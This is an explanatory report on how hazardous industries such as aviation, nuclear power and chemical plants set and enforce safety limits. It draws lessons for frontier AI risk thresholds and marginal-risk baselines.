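# Setting Safety Limits and Getting Them Kept: Lessons from Aviation, Medicine and Other Hazardous Work for AI

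## What a safety boundary is and why work drifts towards it

A safety limit is a value or rule that the people running a hazardous activity must not cross, such as a maximum speed, a highest dose or a lowest altitude. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and the chemical industry all depend on such limits. A limit can fail because people cross it, or because it was set in the wrong place, even if everyone keeps to it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now set their own limits in published safety frameworks, which list levels of AI ability and the safeguards that must be in place when a model reaches them. These companies have a much shorter record of accidents to learn from than airlines or hospitals, which is a reason to look at how older industries set and kept their limits.

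### Boundary, limit and margin

Hazardous work seldom involves only one person and one machine. Its outcome usually depends on what safety researchers call a socio-technical system, meaning people, machines, organisations and rules that act together. For example, Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) charts an accident in which a lorry carrying oil went off the road and the oil reached a drinking-water supply. The chart includes the driver's speed, the snow and another truck blocking the way, but also the haulier's timetable, the design of the tank, the budget for road maintenance and national transport policy.

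On any bend in such a road, the lorry's tyres lose their grip at a certain speed. That speed is the *safety boundary*, the point beyond which serious harm becomes likely. It changes from hour to hour with the rain, the tread and the load, and nobody knows it exactly. The speed on the sign before the bend is a *limit*. Unlike the boundary, it is a number somebody chose, and they may have been wrong about where the boundary lies.

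The *margin* is the distance between the limit and the boundary, or between normal operation and the limit. If the tyres lose their grip at 80 km/h, the speed limit is 60 and most drivers do 50, the margin is 20 km/h between the limit and the boundary, and 10 km/h between normal driving and the limit. The limit is a *hard limit* if the engine has a governor that the driver cannot switch off. It is a *soft limit* if the car only sounds a buzzer, or has a pedal that stiffens but gives way to a firm push.

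In *A Brief Look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, the physician Richard Cook (2015) used "marginal boundary" to mean the rules, policies and regulations around a piece of work, which this report calls limits. He called crossing a limit an incident and crossing the safety boundary itself an accident. Accidents are rare even though incidents are common, so people can break a limit many times without harm, and every harmless crossing looks like evidence that the limit was too strict.

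### How work moves towards the edge

Rasmussen came to the subject as a control engineer. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing safety systems for industrial plants. After comparing the results with accident records, the group found that it also had to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, then managers and regulators. By 1997 Rasmussen thought that "human error" explained little, although he noted that accident reviews often name it as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. People who write instructions usually have one task in mind, while the person at work is handling several and has to fill in what the instructions leave out. Practically nobody follows instructions to the letter, and civil servants can stage a strike simply by following theirs exactly. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident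 will nearly always find one, often a rule that people were routinely breaking.

Rasmussen proposed describing the forces that act on the work. His model starts with all the ways a group of people could do a job, which he drew as a space with three edges. Beyond the first edge, the business fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff can or will bear. Beyond the third, people lose control of the hazard. This third edge is the safety boundary, which he called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

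Within this space, people constantly vary how they work. They try a shortcut, change the order of two steps or cover for an absent colleague. Rasmussen compared these small variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would not move the work in any particular direction, but two steady pressures also act on it. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure, and staff look for the way that takes the least effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. The likely result is *drift*, a gradual movement of everyday practice towards that boundary that nobody decided on. If the work crosses the boundary and the crossing is irreversible, an accident may follow.

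Rasmussen's diagram also has a perceived boundary, which lies short of the real one. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a blog essay on his work, explains that the two differ because nobody knows exactly where the real boundary is. Safety campaigns act as a counter-pressure that holds people back at the perceived line, but only while somebody keeps the campaign going, whereas the pressures of cost and effort need no upkeep.

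In many kinds of work, people notice when they are getting close to the boundary. Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* gives the example of drivers in the Paris rush hour, who survive because they see the effects of their slips at once and can correct them. Getting close is harder to notice in large hazardous plants, whose designers rely on *defence in depth*, several independent protections arranged so that no single fault can cause a disaster. With these in place, when somebody disables one protection or lets it decay, the plant runs as it did the day before.

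Suppose that a plant has three barriers and that each fails once in every hundred times it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. If two of the barriers have already lapsed unnoticed, protection fails once in a hundred times, and measurements of production will not show the change. Rasmussen therefore expected that finding such faults sooner would help more than making them rarer. He thought high availability was necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he disputed the argument, then current in the nuclear industry, that a plant with high availability and smooth production is probably safe.

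Under defence in depth, whether a shortcut is safe depends on which other defences are still working, and the people responsible for those defences may be in another department or company. The safety boundary for one person's work can therefore move because of something a stranger did last year.

### The Zeebrugge ferry disaster

On 6 March 1987 the passenger and vehicle ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* flooded and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after sailing with her bow doors open. The British government's summary page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193, of which the formal investigation of 1987 had confirmed 188.

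Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree with roots in six areas: the design of the vessel, the design of the harbours, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. These led to two conditions that were both necessary for the capsize, an unstable ship and a changed procedure for docking and leaving. The ship was unstable because a shipyard had added equipment that made it heavier, truck companies' routines produced excess loads, and there were too many passengers. The operations managers had also transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, and the docking procedure changed. Time pressure, standing orders, the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns contributed too, and the crew came to rely on quick but unsafe rules of thumb, labelled "unsafe heuristics" in the chart.

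None of the people whose decisions appear in the tree was trying to endanger the ship. Each was saving money or time in one part of the business, and none could see the state of the defences that the others controlled. An investigator can easily put the combination together afterwards, but the people making the decisions, Rasmussen wrote, "very likely will not see the wood for the trees". *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) makes the general point that the decisions that prepare the way for an accident are usually sound by a local criterion, given the time pressure and short-term incentives. A decision can be sound for a department's budget and still break a rule; the tree includes excess passengers, for example.

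Rasmussen concluded from cases like this that once the conditions for an accident are in place, ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour will trigger it, and that if an extra precaution had prevented that particular act, another would very likely have done the same later. This is plausible for Zeebrugge but hard to test, because nobody can find out what would have happened over the following year if the bow doors had been shut. He also argued that competitive pressure produces a systematic migration towards accident, citing court reports on Zeebrugge, the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough and the Chernobyl reactor accident. Because all four cases ended in catastrophe, they can show how drift led to disaster, but not how many organisations under the same pressure stayed well within safe limits.

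### Making the boundary visible

If ordinary adaptation carries work towards the boundary, punishing people for departing from a procedure will do little to stop it. Rasmussen wanted to control behaviour "by making the boundaries explicit and known", and to give people the chance to learn to cope near them. Rasmussen and Svedung later added counteracting the pressures that push work towards the boundaries.

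Rasmussen doubted that the more obvious remedy, a wider margin, would help much by itself, because people adapt to the extra room and use it up. He cited traffic studies that found this happening after anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths were introduced. Safety then depends on how the system behaves near the boundary. Suppose a haulier replaces tyres that slide a little before losing grip with tyres that hold up to a higher speed but then lose grip all at once. If the drivers take bends faster than before, they are as close to losing control as they ever were and have less chance of recovering. On Rasmussen's account, such an improvement can leave people less safe.

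Some traffic psychologists explained the same findings by "risk homeostasis", the idea that people keep the risk they perceive at a steady level. Rasmussen thought that people respond to how a system handles as they approach the boundary, rather than to an abstract quantity called risk. If he was right, designers have more reason for hope, because a display or control that lets people sense they are nearing the boundary can change what they do.

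Rasmussen suggested that working within visible limits might be cheaper than operating "blind" with fixed, over-cautious safety factors. Working close to a known boundary might also be safer than demanding a very large margin, which is likely to shrink unpredictably under pressure.

How far to accept this argument depends on how well anyone knows where the boundary is. The traffic findings concern individual road users, who get an immediate response from the road. A shipping company or chemical firm gets no such response, and Rasmussen's extension of the findings to companies is largely an analogy. His doubts about margins apply when a margin is there to absorb variation in what people do. But a margin also covers ignorance of where the boundary is, and a display cannot replace it there, because nobody knows what the display should show. Practice near the boundary has limits too. A driver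 can learn to handle a skid on an empty track, but no one can rehearse the loss of a real reactor, so operators have to train on a simulator, which is only as good as its designers' idea of the boundary.

### What the model leaves open

Rasmussen's diagram has no units. It gives a reason to expect work to move towards the safety boundary, but does not show where the boundary is in any actual workplace or how to measure the remaining distance.

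How people find that out depends on the hazard, and Rasmussen distinguished three situations. Where accidents are small and frequent, as with most workplace injuries, a company can count them to see whether its precautions work. Aircraft crashes, train collisions and hotel fires are rarer and larger, and designers have improved safety by studying each accident and changing the design. Society cannot wait for accidents at a nuclear plant, so analysts have to model in advance how a failure would spread and estimate its probability from data on the separate parts. Operators must then maintain the conditions assumed in the analysis for as long as the plant runs, though Rasmussen complained that the documents were of little use to them in practice. He also called the identification of hazards "an art rather than a systematic science".

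Predictive analysis works best for tightly coupled plants whose structure is stable and well understood. For less structured work, Rasmussen wrote in 1997, finding the boundaries of safe operation was "still a research issue". Frontier AI falls between the two. The harms its developers most want to prevent are rare and very large, so learning from accidents is too slow. But a general-purpose model used for thousands of different tasks lacks the fixed layout that lets an engineer trace a failure through a plant.

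A safety boundary may move even after somebody has located it. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to hospitals and described safety there as changing, often over short periods. Hospitals once had enough slack for one unit to absorb a surge in demand without much effect on the rest. Without that slack, trouble in one unit spreads to others, and a way of working that was safe in the morning may not be safe by the evening. The safety researcher David Woods, whose views *Transgressing the boundaries* sets beside Rasmussen's, starts from an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes within which it can fly. An envelope has several edges, and crossing any of them can cause an accident. Woods thinks commercial pressure mainly makes a system brittle, so that it performs badly as it nears an edge, and the remedy he studies is the system's ability to extend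 its envelope when an edge comes close. Rasmussen's model draws attention to how far away the boundary is, and Woods's work adds how well the system copes when it gets there.

Rasmussen and Svedung turned the model into questions about an organisation: whether its decision-makers can see the boundaries around their work, whether they understand the system they control, whether the daily flow of work prompts them to think about risk, and whether managers will pay to keep the defences in repair. A reader can examine a single limit in much the same way, taking the tasks in the order in which they arise:

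1. Which harm is the limit meant to prevent, and how rare must that harm be?
2. How did anyone get from that judgement to this particular value or rule, and how much margin did they leave for what they did not know?
3. Can the people doing the work see how close they are to the limit, and can the public see whether they keep to it?
4. When the work reaches the limit, does a machine stop it or must a person, and who can override the stop?
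5. Who may grant exceptions or move the limit, and would anyone notice if everyday practice moved first?
6. Who outside the organisation checks, and what happens after a breach?

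## Deciding which outcomes are unacceptable and how rare they must be

A *risk criterion* sets how severe and how frequent a harm may be before it is unacceptable. If a regulator forbids explosions but gives no frequency, a factory cannot tell whether it needs two relief valves or ten. A limit of one failure a year is also unclear unless the regulator names the harm, because even a blown fuse could count as a failure. A complete criterion also gives the exposure over which to count the harm, such as one person's working year, one plant's year of operation or one hour of flight.

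### Britain's tolerability bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. When HSE published the guidelines, it quoted his statement that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk."

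HSE later extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts hazards into three bands by a person's yearly chance of dying from them. For workers, a risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups. For members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both, and HSE would not usually ask for further precautions. In between, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the activity's benefits, provided the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

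HSE admitted that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on companies therefore comes from the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. The meaning of that duty comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a particular company can afford the precaution. It has no formula for deciding what counts as grossly disproportionate, and the final decision rests with the courts.

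HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that, where the risk is high, costs might have to reach ten times the benefits before an operator could refuse a safety measure. Suppose 20 workers each face a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year, and a new shut-off system would halve it. Over 25 years the system would prevent 0.05 deaths on average, worth about £82,500. If the system costs £500,000, the operator may refuse it when the threshold is three times the benefits but must install it when the threshold is ten times.

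HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament. The chemical-site guidance extended the criterion by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident killing 500 or more could have a chance of at most 1 in 50,000 a year. This treats one accident with 500 deaths as no worse than ten with 50 each. But HSE believes that society minds one accident killing ten people more than ten accidents killing one each, and to reflect this the tolerable frequency would have to fall faster as deaths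 increase.

A yearly probability of death does not capture every public concern, because people can also care about who is at risk and who should have protected them. In the late 1990s the public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still took action because some landlords were skipping safety checks and endangering their tenants. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies running adventure activities, although deaths had been rare.

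### One in a billion flight hours

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than the manufacturers, decides how rare *catastrophic failure conditions* must be. The training firm Sassofia (2023) defines these as failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each one must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all the aircraft of one type, which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane.

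The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a broader objective, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Nobody can check a design against that total before analysing every system, so regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. Sassofia (2024), describing the European version of the rule, calls the assumption of 100 arbitrary. If a new aircraft had 300 such conditions, each could meet its limit while the total was three times the objective.

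Different units explain much of why one in a billion sounds far stricter than HSE's limits. If every accident caused by system failures were fatal, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year in aircraft that only just meet the overall objective would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying in one each year. That is close to the rate HSE recorded in farming.

### A number, a duty or a ban

A fixed numerical limit gives everyone the same minimum protection and gives designers a target before they start. HSE noted the objection that such limits lead analysts to assume the worst case, which overstates the risk and makes companies spend heavily for little benefit. A limit can also encourage people to stop reducing risk once they have met it.

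A cost-weighted duty avoids that problem, because even a company well below the limit must install a cheap guard that would save lives. The duty also becomes more demanding as safety equipment gets cheaper. But on its own it sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could continue if making it safer cost enough. HSE therefore set a fixed limit and applied the duty to risks below it. It also expects companies to follow established good practice, so most of them do not have to calculate anything. It does not require every industry to use the most advanced protection available, since that could force a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

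An absolute ban is easier to apply to a particular action or design than to an outcome. Some people want to ban harms that they find morally unacceptable or too extreme to risk at any probability. But nobody can reduce the chance of most accidents to zero while the activity continues, so banning the outcome leaves open how much precaution is enough. The FAA's guidance on designing aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), includes a design rule that a single failure should not prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. An inspector can look for a single point of failure in a design without trusting anyone's estimate of how often the part breaks. Designers must also allow for further failures on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

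### Why testing cannot prove one in a billion

Suppose that a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If it does run that long without failing, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the value of λ that makes this probability 0.05, which is 2.996/n, or about 3/n. A thousand hours without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per hour.

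To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run without failing for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a significant design change would mean starting again. The overall objective of one accident in 10 million hours is easier to check. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach the necessary 30 million hours in about eight years, though they would be carrying passengers during that time.

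Engineers therefore test the parts and estimate the whole system's failure rate from how the parts fit together. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours for a flight computer, they need 300,000 hours without a failure, which takes about four months with 100 computers running. If the aircraft has two of these computers and needs only one, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, provided their failures are independent.

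The two computers' failures are often not independent. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that affects both, such as overheating in the compartment they share, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often. A third computer in the same compartment would hardly help. Hidden failures are a different problem. If one computer can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of action for about 0.5 per cent of the time. The aircraft will then lose both computers about 5 times in 100 million hours, fifty times the limit. AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024) reported that the FAA had changed its rules to reduce the risk from hidden failures in critical systems. The FAA's proposal, summarised in Sofema Online's *Consideration Reference Notice of Proposed Change to FAA*, included a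 limit on the likelihood that a hidden failure and one other failure would together cause a catastrophe.

Software does not wear out, so data on component failures are of little use. A programming mistake is present in every copy and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. Aviation therefore relies on *design assurance*, which means controlling how people specify, write and check the code. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe how developers use the standard ARP 4754 to decide how critical each aircraft function is, and DO-178 to document and check the software throughout its development. Design assurance makes mistakes less likely but does not produce a failure rate, and careful programmers can still implement a bad specification perfectly. The FAA's 1988 guidance recommends combining safe-design techniques because using only one is "seldom" adequate. Engineers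 therefore arrive at the figure of one in a billion by argument, and nobody can confirm it by testing before the aircraft enters service. It may be badly wrong if they have overlooked a way for the aircraft to fail.

### Stating AI limits as risk

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless they took adequate precautions. They could define these thresholds by the level of risk or by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, the levels of AI ability listed in their safety frameworks.

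A capability threshold does not specify how likely or how severe a harm may be. If a model can help somebody make a weapon, the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want one, whether they can get the materials and what other obstacles they face. The same model may be much more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted laboratories can use it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers find it harder to justify their choice of safeguards when they do not connect a threshold to a specific way harm could happen. Capability tests are also a poor guide to some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights.

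Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, would start with how much risk society is willing to accept from AI. They would eventually express this limit as probability times severity per unit of time, and they cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one precedent. For now, they would accept a description of the harm with a number for its probability, such as a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the figure through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own until then. A developer that refuses to name a figure still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

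The 10 per cent figure in this example is only illustrative, but it shows that a written criterion is useful because readers can challenge it. They can object that the number is far too high, or ask whether it applies to one model or the whole industry. If five developers each ran an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 41 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues note that safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and seldom explain how to decide whether the total is acceptable.

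*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends combining likelihood with severity. Because both are uncertain, it recommends a margin of safety, with thresholds set at a "substantial" increase in risk rather than a "severe" one. For a model that anyone can download, this might mean a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. If the statistical uncertainty in a test result overlaps the threshold, the paper says the developer should collect more data. It also argues that developers should not set the thresholds alone, and cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set them.

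They call intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit can justify them, although they would weigh benefits against lesser risks. This still requires deciding how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk of it is intolerable, and most of their proposals don't specify that. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources. They explain that, without reliable estimates of risk, they prefer cautious thresholds that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better ones.

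The lack of reliable estimates is the main argument against risk criteria for AI. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may span too wide a range to give a clear threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single score can look more precise than it is, and that some harms, such as losing control of an AI system, have no past cases to count. Aviation's methods are of limited help because a general-purpose model lacks the fixed layout of an aircraft. The aviation definitions that Sassofia reproduces also leave out sabotage, whereas many of the worst harms from AI would involve someone trying to cause them.

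Levy and Perl propose a statistical method for part of this problem. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, and testers would calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The method makes many small random changes to an input and, after each change, records the highest confidence the system assigns to any wrong answer. It fits a normal curve to these scores and uses the tail to estimate how often the system would fail. This can give a much smaller estimate than the 3/n rule would from the same tests, but it assumes that the curve is accurate where there are few or no observations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold, and they exclude deliberate attacks. The method may suit an automatic braking system, but it cannot estimate how often people will misuse a chatbot.

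A risk criterion can still be useful. The FAA cannot test for a one-in-a-billion risk either, but it uses that number to set how strong a manufacturer's safety argument has to be. A public criterion for AI could serve the same purpose. Developers could still use capability thresholds to decide when to act, but they would have to explain why their safeguards at each threshold keep the risk below the public figure. At present that explanation would rest heavily on expert judgement, so the criterion would give much weaker assurance than the FAA's does.

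### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Many developers ask about a new model's *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline situation. This comparison can be reasonable. If a model only repeats instructions anyone can find in a library, withholding it may prevent little harm and deprive people of its benefits. European transport regulation contains a similar idea, that a new system should be no riskier than the best existing ones.

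How much risk a new model adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that the chance of a particular attack is 1 per cent a year if attackers have only internet search, 2 per cent if they have the best existing model and 2.1 per cent if they have a new one. The new model raises the risk by a twentieth compared with the existing model, but more than doubles it compared with internet search. If society had decided to tolerate no more than 1.5 per cent, both models would be unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models, which makes the developers' claims about marginal risk hard to compare.

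A baseline that moves with each release also lets risk accumulate. If every new model is 5 per cent riskier than the one before and each passes because the increase is small, the risk doubles after about 15 releases. Ziosi and colleagues call this unnoticed rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with ordinary tools such as internet search, but warn that using existing models as the baseline could make the overall risk grow exponentially. They are most concerned about models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall those copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual increase, but society would still have to decide how much risk above that baseline to tolerate.

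## Turning an acceptable level of risk into a working limit

To keep a reactor within a criterion such as one fatal accident in 10,000 years, an operator needs a temperature, pressure or water level that a gauge can show, and an instruction for what to do when the gauge reaches it. To set that limit, engineers find the physical boundary and choose a quantity that they can measure in time to act. They then subtract allowances for delay and measurement error, and fit the alarm and the normal operating range into the space that is left. This produces nested limits, each with some room before the next.

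### From the boundary to the gauge

Engineers start by identifying what could break. A water-cooled reactor has three barriers that keep radioactive material in: metal tubes that hold the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes that hold the tubes and the cooling water, and a containment building that surrounds them all. These barriers fail in different ways, so one reactor needs limits on several quantities. For example, the tubes fail if they get too hot, and the vessel fails if the pressure gets too high.

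Often nobody can measure the quantity that matters most. A nuclear reactor doesn't have a thermometer in every fuel tube, so operators infer the tubes' condition from the reactor's power and from the pressure, flow and temperature of the cooling water. A good substitute measurement has to change early enough for an operator or an automatic system to act on it. A radiation monitor in the plant's chimney would reliably detect burst fuel tubes, but too late to prevent them from bursting.

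Analysts then work out how far the quantity could rise in a severe accident before the protection takes effect. ISA (2000), a recommended practice from an American society of instrument engineers, describes how this analysis produces *analytical limits*. If protective action starts before the true value passes the analytical limit, it should end the disturbance before the plant reaches its safety limit. But the gauge may not show the true value, so the setpoint has to leave a margin below the analytical limit.

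### A worked example

Suppose a closed vessel fails at a pressure of 100 units, and in the worst accident its designers consider, the pressure rises by 1 unit per second. The instruments take one second to respond and the relief valve takes another four to stop the rise, so the pressure climbs 5 units after it reaches the level that triggers the valve. That level must therefore be a true pressure of no more than 95 units, which is the analytical limit.

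The sensor may be wrong by up to 1.5 units and the electronics by up to 2.0. If the two errors are independent, they are unlikely both to be at their worst in the same direction, so engineers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares: √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. They subtract this from 95 to get a setpoint of 92.5. If they had ignored the errors and set the valve to open at a reading of 95, and the gauge had read 2.5 too low, the true pressure would have reached 97.5 before the five-second response began. The pressure would then have peaked at 102.5 and the vessel would have failed, even though the valve worked as designed.

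The square-root method assumes that the errors are independent. If heat from a steam leak makes both instruments read low, their errors add up to 3.5 and the setpoint should be 91.5. An error that is always in the same direction, such as a gauge that always reads 1 unit low, also needs its own full allowance because chance will never cancel it out.

The designers set the alarm at 88 and normal operation at 80. The 8-unit gap keeps ordinary fluctuations from setting off the alarm several times a day. In the worst accident, the pressure rises from 88 to 92.5 in 4.5 seconds, which is too fast for a person to understand the alarm and respond, so protection depends entirely on the automatic valve. If a partly blocked pipe makes the pressure rise by half a unit a minute, the operator has nine minutes to respond. The alarm is therefore useful mainly against slow disturbances.

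The designers in this example know that the vessel fails at 100. Real engineers can't be certain of the failure point, because test results vary, steel ages and their calculation may be wrong. They therefore set the official safety limit below their best estimate of that point and derive everything else from the limit.

Frontier AI development has delays too. If a developer tests a model only every few weeks during training, the model can pass a capability threshold between tests, and building the safeguards may take months more. A developer that starts work on the safeguards only when a test shows the model at the threshold has allowed for neither delay.

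### Technical specifications for American reactors

Every American power reactor has *technical specifications*, a list of limits and required actions that its owner must follow. They form an appendix to the operating licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). The company applying for the licence proposes them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can add more. The governing regulation, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), requires them to follow from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications will contain the same limit. This keeps the plant within the conditions that the analysts studied, because nobody has shown that it is safe outside them.

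*Safety limits* restrict process variables to protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, its operators must shut it down. The company must notify the NRC, find the cause and record its reasons for the corrective action it takes, and it may not restart the reactor until the NRC gives permission. These requirements apply even if the reactor exceeded the limit only briefly and nothing was damaged.

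*Limiting safety system settings* are the values at which automatic protective devices are set to act. Where a variable has a safety limit, the company must choose a setting that lets the automatic action correct the problem before the reactor exceeds that limit. In the worked example, 92.5 would be such a setting. If the company finds that the automatic system is not working as required, it must take "appropriate action", which may include shutting down, and must notify the NRC and review the cause. The required response is less strict than for a safety limit because the fault may have appeared while the plant was running normally.

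*Limiting conditions for operation* set the lowest level of performance that a plant's required equipment must meet for the plant to operate. The eCFR requires one for the control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration in the parts holding the coolant under pressure, for the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, and for the equipment that the analysis relies on to control an accident. It also requires one for anything else that experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety. When a reactor does not meet a limiting condition, its operators must shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit until it meets the condition again.

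The remedy usually includes a time limit for repairs. The regulation leaves these limits to each plant's specifications. If one of two emergency cooling systems is out of service, operators typically have 72 hours to restore it before they must start shutting down the reactor. In a letter to reactor owners, the NRC explained that its standard specifications mostly require every duplicate part of a safety system to be working, so that no single failure can disable the system. The plant lacks that protection while one part is under repair, and the time limit restricts how long this can last.

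Another example with invented numbers shows why the repair time matters. Suppose that a reactor has two emergency pumps and needs only one, that each pump fails once in every hundred times it is needed, and that the accident they guard against happens once in 1,000 years. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of an accident with no working pump is about 1 in 10 million a year. While one pump is being repaired, the risk is a hundred times higher. Three days of repairs then add as much risk as 300 days of normal operation, and a month of repairs adds as much as eight years. But if no repair time were allowed, the operators would have to shut down the reactor for every worn bearing, and a shutdown puts demands of its own on the plant.

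*Surveillance requirements* are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the other limits still hold. The regulation sets no separate penalty for a failed test, but under the NRC's standard specifications, equipment that fails a required test normally fails its limiting condition too, and the time allowed for repairs starts to run. The setpoint calculation also depends on the test schedule. If a sensor's readings can drift by 0.1 units a month, an allowance of 1.2 units covers a year between calibrations, and a company that stretches the interval to two years uses up margin without changing any setpoint. The NRC's guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, therefore covers instrument maintenance as well as the choice of setpoints.

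The specifications also record design features that would significantly affect safety if altered, and the management arrangements for running the plant. They leave out much of the safety analysis. However, under the eCFR, if an old licence designates no specifications, the entire safety analysis report serves as the specifications. An operator cannot watch every assumption in such a report, and a long list can hide the few values that need an immediate response.

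The same regulation requires a reactor's protective action to be automatic, but lets plants that reprocess used fuel use automatic or manual action. If a reprocessing plant exceeds a safety limit, its operators must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected part, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". Stopping is usually the safe response, but in some chemical processes, switching everything off also stops the stirring or cooling that keeps a reaction under control.

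### Limits on aircraft, chemical plants and power grids

A pilot who breaks a limit cannot respond by switching the aircraft off. Designers of large aircraft choose a dive speed and must show that the structure is strong enough at all speeds up to it. American rules also require a lower maximum operating speed, which pilots may not deliberately exceed in normal service. The gap between the two must be wide enough to make it highly improbable that a pilot will reach the dive speed by accident. One way to calculate the gap is to work out how much speed a cruising aircraft gains if it noses down by 7.5 degrees and flies on for 20 seconds before the pilot pulls it out. This allowance is like the 5 units in the worked example, but it covers a human response instead of a valve's. Slowing down too much is also dangerous, because below a certain speed the wings stop producing enough lift.

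Chemical plants often have dangers in both directions too. If a reaction vessel is too cool, the ingredients may build up without reacting and then all react at once when the temperature rises again. The American process-safety rule (eCFR) covers sites with large quantities of particularly hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to document safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Employers must also evaluate the consequences of going outside those limits, and OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, expects at least a qualitative estimate. Their written operating procedures must include steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Unlike nuclear reactor owners, these employers do not need a regulator to approve each limit before starting up.

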